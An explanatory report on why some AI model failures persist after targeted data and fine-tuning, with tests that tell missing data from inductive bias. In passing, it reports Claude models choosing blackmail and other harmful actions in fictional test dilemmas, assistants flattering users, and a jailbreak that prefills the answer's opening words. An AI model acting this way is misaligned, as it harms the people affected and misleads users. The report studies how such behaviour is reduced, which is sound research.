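# Why some AI failures survive targeted data and fine-tuning

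## What persistent failures are and where a model's behaviour comes from

A persistent failure is a known error of an AI model that remains, at least partly, after developers collect data or run training specifically to remove it. Many of these attempts, called targeted repairs, work. Others reduce the error quickly and then stall. A well-measured example is image models drawing the wrong number of objects.

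FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), often draws the wrong number of objects. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by training it on artificial pictures of 1 to 50 objects on a grey background, each captioned with the correct count. They then tested it on rabbits, which appeared in none of the training pictures. Before this training, the model missed the requested number by 13.8 on average. The average miss fell to 4.30 after training on 1,000 pictures, but was still 4.05 with 100,000 and 4.53 with 500,000. The first thousand pictures therefore removed more than two thirds of the error, and expanding the set to 500,000 brought no further improvement. Every run had the same maximum length, roughly 640,000 picture viewings, so the larger sets gave the model more variety but less repetition.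 No run reached 23% exact accuracy, even on the training data, which is hard to explain by a shortage of examples.

Researchers have studied five failures closely enough to ask why they last. Models miscount letters in words, items in lists and objects in pictures. Language models that have learned a fact in one direction ("A is B") often cannot recall it in the other ("B is A"). Image generators draw hands with extra, missing or fused fingers. Chat assistants tend to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. Assistants trained to refuse harmful requests remain open to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get the forbidden answer.

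### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, also known as weights, to lower a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

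The loss is 0.69 for a token to which the model gave a 50% chance and 4.6 for one to which it gave a 1% chance. The formula has no term for truth or helpfulness, and the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next, using the same loss on example prompts paired with desired responses. Preference training then uses judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgments and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Some developers add a further round of reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this round as replacing the reward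 model with a fixed rule, such as a check that a sum is right.

These stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training a fully open model. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the larger version took about 47 days of computing before assistant training began and 9 days after. For the preceding model, OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text, 939,000 supervised examples and 378,000 preference examples. A targeted repair with 10,000 examples would be about 1% the size of that supervised set. The later stages still turn a model that continues text into an assistant, so size doesn't measure influence. But a repair always starts from a network that pretraining has already shaped.

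### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the image generators in the research on hands and counting are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a picture x₀ and some random noise ε and blend them:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the blend is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the picture's caption. Older designs learn to predict the noise, while FLUX and similar models learn the direction in which the blend moves as t changes. Either way, the training loss measures how well the network undoes noise across the whole picture, with no separate term for whether the number of fingers or rabbits is right.

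To generate an image, the program starts at t = 1 with a random image, called the starting noise, and uses the network's predictions to change it in small steps until t = 0. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the network uses at every step. Many systems also compute each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference. This technique is called classifier-free guidance (*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, 2026). If the steps add no more randomness, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the picture, so the noise can affect how well the picture matches the prompt.

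### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner is given three arithmetic problems with their answers: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, and 192 − 189 = 3. The next problem is 68 − 60. Doing the arithmetic gives 8, while adding one to the previous answer gives 4. Both rules fit the three examples perfectly, so which one the learner uses must depend on something in the learner.

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to pick one solution among the many that fit its data. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as everything other than the data that influences the solution.

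The sums come from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested saved copies of Olmo 3 from successive points in its pretraining on problems like these. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. The three examples were in the prompt, so the experiment shows which rule an already trained network picks up from them, not which rule training instils. Even so, it shows that a model's bias can flip between two copies that look equally capable.

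Inductive bias has at least four sources. One is architecture, the way a network's parts connect. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) compares three architectures trained on images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label equally well. All three relied mainly on colour. Two ignored the other cues entirely, while the third, a convolutional network, also learned to use each of them a little.

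The training objective, which is what the loss measures, also shapes a model's behaviour. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models trained to guess the next word would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

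The optimiser, the algorithm that uses the loss to update the weights, also affects a model's behaviour. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of the same handwritten digits, one after another. Networks trained with an optimiser called Shampoo retained more of what they had learned from the earlier versions than networks trained with two standard optimisers. Because the networks were so small, the experiment illustrates the paper's position more than it measures the effect in large models.

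The last source of a model's behaviour is its starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues trained four architectures to learn a simple concept from five labelled images. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 72% with random starting weights, and from 82% to 86% with starting weights prepared on similar tasks, so the gap between architectures also narrowed. All four still failed on problems far from that preparation. Starting weights are probably the most important source for anyone repairing a finished model, because the repair starts from the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues gave the same assistant training to two copies of Olmo 3, saved at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. On robustness to a jailbreak that supplies the opening words of the answer, the earlier copy scored 53% and the later copy scored 21%.

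Nobody can yet predict which inductive biases a design will produce. Matching a training method to a dataset still relies largely on trial and error, as *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) acknowledges.

### Why a failure can outlast a targeted repair

The simplest explanation is a coverage gap, a failure that comes from too few training examples of a case. More such examples would remove it by definition, but the gap may be too large to fill. Web data have a long tail of rare things, and *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that models of every size it tested did worse on 290 rare categories. Combinations multiply the cases to cover, since ten objects in ten poses make a hundred. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on combinations absent from training. Training on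 a greater variety of combinations helped, but adding more pictures of the familiar ones did not solve the problem. A developer who collects thousands of near-duplicates may therefore not narrow the gap.

Alternatively, the training signal may reward the failure. If raters on average prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, a reward model will learn that preference, and more judgments from the same raters will reinforce it. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists this among the causes of human-like biases in language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Selecting training examples by the score of the company's own preference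 model worked less well than simply keeping the examples without misbehaviour. The researchers suspect that the preference model was a poor judge of good conduct in such scenes.

A different obstacle is an inductive bias against the right solution, which can lead a learner to settle on another rule even when the data is ample and correctly labelled. Wen and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on letter-counting problems in which all the worked examples shared one answer and the test question had a different one. The 7-billion-parameter version stayed near 0% accuracy throughout pretraining. Adding cases where the rules disagree, such as 68 − 60 = 8, may not correct the learner's rule, because a network with billions of weights can store that case as an exception and keep adding one everywhere else.

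Sometimes a model has the right answer internally but doesn't give it, which is an expression failure. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions did, and the model answered YES every time. A linear probe, a simple model fitted to the network's internal activity, separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's own probabilities for YES and NO ranked the cases nearly as well, at 0.89, but every case fell on the YES side of the threshold. Moving that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. More logic examples would have been a poor fix, because the model had mostly done the logic already. Other expression failures are harder to correct. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions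 on which a model's internal scores put the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

In a prior override, a closely related failure, the model follows what is usually true instead of what the input shows. GPT-4's trouble with the cipher fits this description, because the coded message determined the answer but the model drifted towards a more likely sentence.

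Finally, a repair may work on its own examples but on little else. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced dilemmas much like those in the test and behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model on separate audits. The improvement carried over when they used a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a different method, training on documents about well or badly behaved AIs. Documents about badly behaved AIs changed the model in settings close to those documents, but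 the effect tended to vanish after later training in reasoning. Neither kind of document made much difference in realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their documents survived reinforcement learning, so the choice of documents or model evidently matters.

One failure can have several of these causes. Claude's early safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, which is a coverage gap for a model that acts through tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then fell back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI in a dramatic story would do, and it did misbehave more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The effect of the first repair also stayed close to its training examples. When a failure has several causes, a partial improvement from new data is weak evidence about which one dominates, because the data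 could remove one cause and leave the others.

### Persistence in one model and across generations

A failure can persist in two senses. It can remain in a model of a given size while developers add more and more targeted examples, as miscounting did in FLUX.1-dev, or it can reappear in each new generation of models. A failure often persists in one sense but not the other. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that 41.7% of conversations failed with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with under 10% with newer models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) finds some clusters of errors only in older models and others that continue into newer ones.

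A model can make fewer errors but still make them in the same pattern. OpenAI's o1, a model optimised for step-by-step reasoning, did far better than its predecessors on the tasks behind the cipher result. But in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 was still more accurate, and needed fewer reasoning steps, when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

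When a failure fades, the reason is usually unclear because a new model generation tends to change the data, model size and training method at once. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 0% blackmail rate on tests where Claude 4 did poorly. By then, Anthropic had changed its training documents, example responses and reinforcement learning, and it needed separate experiments on smaller models to show that each change helped.

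## Tests that tell missing data from other causes

When a repair stalls, the developer has to choose between collecting more examples and changing something else. Six tests help with that choice. Some need new training runs, while others can be run on an existing model. Any of them can point to the wrong cause, so a sound diagnosis usually combines several.

### Adding examples and fitting the error curve

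The direct way to look for a coverage gap is to try to fill it. The developer keeps the model, the training method and the test questions fixed, trains on larger and larger sets of targeted examples, and fits a curve to the errors:

error(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of targeted examples, a sets how much error they can remove, and b sets how fast they remove it. The error floor, c, is the error rate that remains no matter how many examples the developer adds. A floor near zero points to a coverage gap, and a high floor to something else.

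In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues fitted this formula to a digit-reading network trained on up to 12,000 examples, to judge whether a three-week run on 60,000 would be worthwhile. The forecast came close to the error they later measured. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits the same formula to the number of fine-tuning examples for a target task.

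Some invented numbers show how it works:

| Targeted examples | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 28.75% |

Model A's error halves with every tenfold increase in examples. The curve 320·n^(−0.301), with a floor of zero, passes through all three points and predicts an error of 5% at a million examples. Model B's error falls by 9 percentage points and then by 2.25, a quarter as much. If every later drop is also a quarter of the one before, the remaining drops total 0.75 percentage points, so the floor is 28%. The fitted curve is 28 + 768·n^(−0.602), which predicts an error of about 28.2% at a million examples.

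The estimate of c, the error floor, is the weak point. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through these three points, so the good fit is no evidence that the formula is right. If model A's last error had been 11% instead of 10%, its estimated floor would have been 3.6% instead of zero. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that estimates of the floor varied greatly between repeated samples of training runs, and they consider them unreliable until the curve begins to flatten.

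Even a curve that looks flat can mislead. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) fitted the formula to simulated curves whose true floor was zero. The fit attributed between 1% and 98% of the error to a floor, depending on the curve's shape. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives a synthetic example in which two curves both came within 1% of the best possible fit but, when extended to 300 times the measured range, differed 75-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. These studies concern resources such as compute and model size, not counts of targeted examples, but the formula has the same weakness in both cases. A long flat stretch inside the measured range, like the one in FLUX.1-dev's counting errors, is therefore better evidence than a floor extrapolated beyond the data.

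Curves can also be flat at the start. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), image classifiers did no better than guessing with fewer than about 25 pictures per category, then improved steadily with more. A developer who stopped at 20 could have wrongly concluded that more data wouldn't help. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), some learning curves don't improve with more data at all. The formula does not describe those curves.

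Even a real floor applies only to a particular setup, since a new data distribution or training procedure can change both the floor and the slope (*Foundations of the Scaling Law*, 2026). Model B's 28% would mean that more examples of the same kind, used in the same way, will not remove the failure. Part of a floor may also come from ambiguity in the question. If a prompt asks where a person was born and two people share that name, more training data cannot show which one the user means. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates out this part of the floor, which is lowered by extra context in the prompt but not by extra training data.

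### Checking the training examples

An easier test is to run the fine-tuned model, without further training, on the examples it was trained on. If it fails on them, missing data cannot explain the failure, because the model has already seen those cases.

Cortes and colleagues show that as the training set grows, the error on new examples falls towards a limit. The error on the training examples rises towards the same limit, because a larger set is harder to fit. A wide gap between the two errors means that more examples should help. If both errors are high and close together, more examples will do little. FLUX.1-dev failed on most of its training examples, even when the set was small enough for training to repeat each picture about 640 times.

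Passing a test is less informative than failing it, because a model can score perfectly on its training data even if it has a coverage gap, relies on a shortcut such as an object's position, or has memorised the examples. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) trained a small network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, using pictures in which each shape always appeared in its own part of the frame. The network scored 100% on the training pictures but 49.9% on a balanced test, in which shapes could appear anywhere.

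Several ordinary features of an experiment can produce a high floor, or a failure on the training examples, even when the model's inductive bias is harmless:

- Many repairs use a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original network stays frozen. The adapter limits how far the repair can change the model, so the floor may disappear when all the weights can move.
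- Training may be too short. With 500,000 pictures, FLUX.1-dev saw each one barely more than once.
- The model may be too small. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A version with 87 million stayed close to the trend on larger sets.
- Labels may be wrong. Errors in the training set teach the wrong answer, and errors in the test set cap the score of even a perfect model. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tried to estimate such caps by curve fitting, but got implausible values (such as 51% on one benchmark) when the measured scores were far from the top.
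- The training settings may be poor. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size of small language model, no regular curve appeared at all. With 256 combinations it was clear and accurate.

### Changing the objective or the architecture

To test for an inductive bias, a developer can keep the same training examples and change the loss function or the network's architecture. If the failure disappears, the examples contained enough information, but the original learner did not use it.

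Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, did this with products of two four-digit numbers. They fine-tuned small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on problems paired with answers. A 2-layer network got fewer than 1% right, and so did a 12-layer one. To see why, number the digits of the two factors a and b from the right, starting at zero. Each digit of the product then comes from a running total:

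total(k) = the sum of aᵢ·bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k, plus the carry from position k − 1

The last digit of total(k) goes into the answer and the rest carries over. A digit in the middle of the product therefore depends on many pairs of digits and on a chain of earlier carries. The network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues then added a second loss term that rewarded the network for holding the running total in a form that a simple linear formula could read, and accuracy rose to 99%.

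This is strong evidence that the network was large enough and that ordinary training led it to a poor solution, but weaker evidence that the data were sufficient. The added term taught the network the running totals, which the plain examples don't include. Anyone could compute them from the digits, but the network still received extra instruction, so the experiment falls somewhere between a change of objective and a change of data.

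Changing the architecture brings other problems. The new network may be better at everything, in which case its success on one failure is little evidence about what caused that failure. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) studied how losses on different datasets relate across many models. According to Lourie and colleagues' summary, models with the same pretraining data and loss have similar capabilities even when their architectures differ. Comparing two architectures at equal loss is therefore fairer than comparing them after equal training. Both architectures also need equally thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs and found one harder to tune at every step, a difficulty that a careless researcher could mistake for an inductive bias.

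### Changing the data and keeping the architecture

The opposite experiment keeps the network and the loss the same and changes the kind of data, rather than adding more examples of the same kind.

Bai and colleagues also trained the same 2-layer design on text that included the intermediate steps of each multiplication, then removed a few more steps in every round until only the problem and the answer remained. The resulting network multiplied with 100% accuracy without writing any steps. A 2-layer transformer can evidently do the task, and this one learned it when the training data changed.

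The failing network had trained on multiplication problems without learning to solve them, so it lacked a particular kind of help rather than examples of multiplication. New data often supply several kinds of help at once, such as more variety, easier cases, a new format or additional information. A developer can narrow down which kind mattered by training a second copy of the network on the same amount of ordinary data for the same time.

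### What a network can represent and what training finds

The multiplication experiments separate two possible meanings of "the model can't multiply." The architecture may be unable to represent multiplication, meaning that no setting of its weights computes it. Or such a setting may exist, but gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, may never reach it.

The 2021 thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* distinguishes three sources of error. Realizability error arises when no setting of the weights computes the right function. Uncertainty error arises when the data fit several functions, and learning deficiency arises when training fails to find the best available setting. More examples mainly reduce uncertainty error, so either of the other two can keep the total error above some minimum however much data is added.

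The standard theoretical example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one symbol flips the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many strings for which no single flip changes its output. Parity has no such strings, and the paper concludes that transformers cannot learn it for long inputs. Researchers have nevertheless hand-designed transformers that compute parity, though *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that some of the design choices are unusable in ordinary gradient training.

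The same gap appears in tasks that apply one operation to the result of another. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes these tasks as surprisingly easy for transformers to express but hard for them to learn. It adds that most proofs of this difficulty concern the hardest function in a class, so they do not show that a given task is hard. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the theory does not address learning. A proof that a transformer could count letters perfectly is therefore no reason to expect fine-tuning to produce one that does. The results on training from random starting weights also may not apply to repairing a pretrained model.

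### Fitting a linear probe

The next test looks inside the model. A researcher freezes its weights, records its activations h (the numbers its neurons produce) at one layer, and fits a linear probe:

score = w·h + d

The test fits only the weights w and the constant d, using questions with known answers. If the score then separates right from wrong on new questions but the model's own output does not, the result points to an expression failure.

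Villuri and colleagues recommend a second measurement before drawing that conclusion. In their logic task, they compared the probe with the margin, the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO. If both separate valid from invalid conclusions, the model's threshold is in the wrong place. If only the probe does, the answer is present but the output doesn't use it. If neither does, the probe has found no answer for the model to output. On a task about following directions through a grid, the smallest model again always answered YES, but the probe scored only 0.58 (0.5 is guessing) for longer routes. The model had probably failed to compute the answer.

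Probes can succeed for the wrong reason. Villuri and colleagues trained probes on 29 types of logical argument and tested them on a thirtieth, to stop them from memorising particular types. They also removed the premises, without which nobody can judge whether a conclusion follows. A probe still scored 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises, so much of the signal came from the wording of the conclusion. When models had to write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

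A probe may find a real signal in the activations that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Showing that the model uses the signal requires an experiment that alters the activations.

Failed probes are ambiguous too. The information may be present in a form that no linear probe can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones. A probe may also test for too coarse a concept. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that narrow networks trained to imitate a wider one levelled off at a higher loss. Probes for six broad concepts, such as whether a text contained code, did not measure what the narrow networks were missing, since their accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on average.

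### Comparing saved stages of training

The remaining test is to find the training stage at which a failure first appears. Researchers give the same questions, scored the same way, to copies of the model saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. If the failure appears only after preference training, the training signal at that stage is the most likely cause. Researchers have used this method to trace sycophancy.

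Villuri and colleagues applied this test to the model that always answered YES. Preference training did not create the problem, because the base model already answered YES nearly every time. A larger base model from the same family did not have this bias and scored 91%.

Any single prompt format favours either the base model or the assistant, because base models continue text while assistants respond to chat messages. When the small assistant received the base model's format, its ability to rank valid above invalid conclusions fell from 0.89 to 0.60. It is also safer to test several saved copies around each change of training stage, because a single copy can be unrepresentative. Olmo 3's results swung so much between neighbouring points in pretraining that a researcher could have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which copy they tested.

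### Two attempts to automate the diagnosis

Sarkar's study, from May 2026, combines two of these ideas in a procedure for image models. It requires a program that can vary each property of a picture separately, such as the position or rotation of a shape. The coverage test checks whether accuracy drops at values that were rare or absent in training. The shortcut test checks whether the model's loss depends on a property that should be irrelevant, using the statistic

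F = variation in loss between groups ÷ variation in loss within groups

where each group contains the pictures that share one value of the property. When the coverage test is positive, the procedure reports a coverage gap, whatever the shortcut test finds. Otherwise a positive shortcut test means a shortcut.

Sarkar had tied shape to horizontal position in the training pictures and limited them to 5 of 40 possible rotations. The procedure found both faults, and 3,000 pictures aimed at them raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Using 3,000 pictures drawn at random from a balanced set raised it slightly more, to 82.4%, but a developer may not have a balanced set.

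The procedure is less decisive than this success suggests. Size and vertical position also had a statistically significant effect on the loss, so by the stated rule they should count as shortcuts, but the paper lists no fault for either. The size effect may only mean that small shapes are harder to recognise. The scheme also has no category for an architecture that cannot learn the task, a misleading training signal or an expression failure, so it would either misclassify each of these as a coverage or shortcut problem or miss it.

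Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Failure Atlas*. Their system, FailureAtlas, combines 758 objects with up to two of 437 attributes, generates 25 pictures of each combination, and has another AI model check them. A combination fails if fewer than 80% of the checks succeed. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, failed on more than 247,000 combinations. The system attributes a failure to data scarcity when the combination's frequency in the training data is below a chosen fraction of the average for combinations with the same number of attributes.

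Failing objects were rarer on average, but this is only a correlation. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the model with more pictures of them, and they warn that adding data may not fully fix a failure classified as scarcity under the rule. Their published breakdown covers only the 162 objects that failed with no attribute attached. Some of these, including "badminton" and "sensor", were relatively common in the training data, which suggests another cause. The rule could also mislabel a prior override as scarcity. A newer model, SDXL Turbo, drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter. Paper helicopters are presumably rare in its training data, but the error may have come from a bias toward the more familiar object.

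### Why "data or bias" is not a clean split

How much an inductive bias limits a learner depends on the amount and kind of data and the amount of computing. The 2-layer network that could not learn multiplication from plain examples learned it from worked steps, with the same architecture and the same next-token loss. Its bias was an obstacle only with the plain examples, so it makes little sense to blame the original failure on the data alone or the bias alone. Size and earlier training also matter, since Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95% on multiplication.

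A successful repair does not necessarily show what caused the failure either. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the small model's accuracy on the logic task rose from 50% to 82%, but its ability to rank valid above invalid conclusions barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89. The examples mostly had the same effect as moving the threshold by hand, so the higher accuracy does not show that the model had needed to see how such problems are solved.

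## Why language models recall a fact in one direction only

Researchers call one-way recall of facts the reversal curse. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" may correctly name Alice's husband but fail to name Bob's wife. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that the usual shorthand, "A is B" without "B is A", can mislead. The reversed statement usually needs a different relation ("wife" instead of "husband"), and some statements have no valid reverse. "John is tall" does not imply "tall is John", so a model makes no error if it fails to produce the second sentence.

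### The 2023 experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. To test facts that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, they used GPT-4 to invent celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on documents about 30 people whose name came before the description, 30 whose description came first, and 30 who appeared in both orders in separate documents. Each sentence came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order, for a total of 3,600 documents.

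The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did well on new questions that followed the same order as its training text. When the training text put the description first, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time. When the training text put the name first, it gave the right description 50% of the time, partly because a long description is harder to match word for word. On questions that reversed the order, it scored 0.1% and 0%, respectively.

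A model could score zero and still have partly learned the fact, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability it gave the right name with the probability it gave a random name from the training set. They tested 12 fine-tuned models in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The right name was not significantly more likely than the random one in any of them.

More data of the same kind didn't help. With 100 paraphrases per fact and 40,000 documents, the smallest model still scored 0% in reverse. The 30 people described in both orders were meant to teach the general pattern that facts can be stated in either order, but the models did not apply it to anyone else. So although it is obvious which sentences are missing, filling this coverage gap for some people did not fill it for the others.

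Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. When they asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named a parent 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 pairs this produced and asked for a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning result because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's assistant training may also have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals. However, Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

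### What training on "A is B" changes

If each phrase counts as one token, the next-token loss on the sentence about Daphne Barrington has three terms:

loss = −log p(Daphne Barrington | start of text)
 − log p(is the director of | Daphne Barrington)
 − log p(A Journey Through Time | Daphne Barrington is the director of)

Training raises all three probabilities. The last, the probability of the title after the name, is the forward fact. Raising the first makes the name more likely at the start of a text, which doesn't help the model answer "Who directed A Journey Through Time?" The answer depends on the probability of the name after the title, and the loss has no term for that. Thirty paraphrases with the name first only add more terms of the same kinds.

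Berglund and colleagues sketch a likely mechanism. An update on the sentence may change the network's representation of Daphne Barrington to include information about the film. Changing the film's representation to include information about the director would also be useful, but it would not lower the loss on the current sentence, and the gradient reflects only that loss.

The direction of the failure comes from the order of words in the training text. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that reversing every text in a corpus would give an essentially equivalent training problem, so a model trained on the reversed corpus should fail in the opposite direction. Other training objectives have the model fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. Even with these objectives, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model trained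 on "A is B" could recall A from B only if its training had included predicting A.

### Two couples in a one-layer model

A missing term in the loss is only part of the explanation, because networks answer many questions correctly that no training example covered. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked out why this one doesn't come for free in a transformer with a single layer. Their model reads a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and scores every candidate answer. They fix the attention so that both words count equally. Apart from a constant factor, the score is then:

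score = W(candidate, name) + W(candidate, relation)

Here W is a matrix of weights with a row for each candidate and a column for each input word. Ma and colleagues also assume that the column for "wife" is the exact negative of the column for "husband". This assumption idealises a pattern in trained models, where relations often correspond to directions in representation space.

Many matrices would answer every forward question correctly, so the result depends on which one training reaches. Ma and colleagues use an earlier theorem about a quantity called the nuclear norm. Any matrix can be split into independent channels, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output. The strength of a channel is called a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of all the singular values. As training continues, the weights keep growing but their proportions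 settle. The theorem links those proportions to the following problem: find the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm for which the right answer to every training question beats every wrong answer by at least 1. (Strictly, it guarantees only a stationary point of an equivalent problem, which may not be the minimum.)

Suppose there are two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and David, and the training data say only who each woman's husband is. Setting the number of couples to two in Ma and colleagues' proof gives this matrix:

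| Candidate answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | David | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Carol | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Bob | 7/12 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| David | −5/12 | 7/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

For Alice's husband, Bob scores 7/12 + 1/6 = 3/4. David, Alice and Carol all score −1/4, so Bob wins by exactly 1.

For Bob's wife, the signs in the last column flip. Alice and Carol each score 0 + 1/6, and both men score −1/6. The model has learned that the answer is one of the wives, but the four cells that should identify the right one are all zero, so it can do no better than chance between the two. Ma and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that this tie occurs with two or more couples, provided the minimisation problem has a single solution.

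The same architecture could store both directions if the cells for Alice given Bob and Carol given David held 1/2, and the cells for Carol given Bob and Alice given David held −1/2. Alice would then score 2/3 as Bob's wife, and Carol would score −1/3. The forward answers would stay the same, because no forward question uses the columns for Bob and David. But the nuclear norm would rise from about 1.41 to 2.41, because the reverse facts need a separate channel. Both matrices fit the training data equally well, so training's tendency towards the one without the reverse facts is an inductive bias in the strict sense.

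When Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer model on ten couples, its weights matched the predicted pattern and its reverse answers did not improve. They also prove that adding sentences with no new facts, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", can break the tie, so it is not a fixed limit of the architecture.

### An earlier analysis

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, had reached a similar result by following the weights through training. Their simplified transformer has a separate weight for each ordered pair of words, so training on "A → B" raises the weight from A to B but doesn't change the weight from B to A. They prove that the probability of a trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of its reverse never exceeds 1/M, where M is the number of words in the vocabulary. The reverse answer is therefore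 no better than a random guess from the whole vocabulary, rather than from wives only, because the relation does not affect the prediction in their model.

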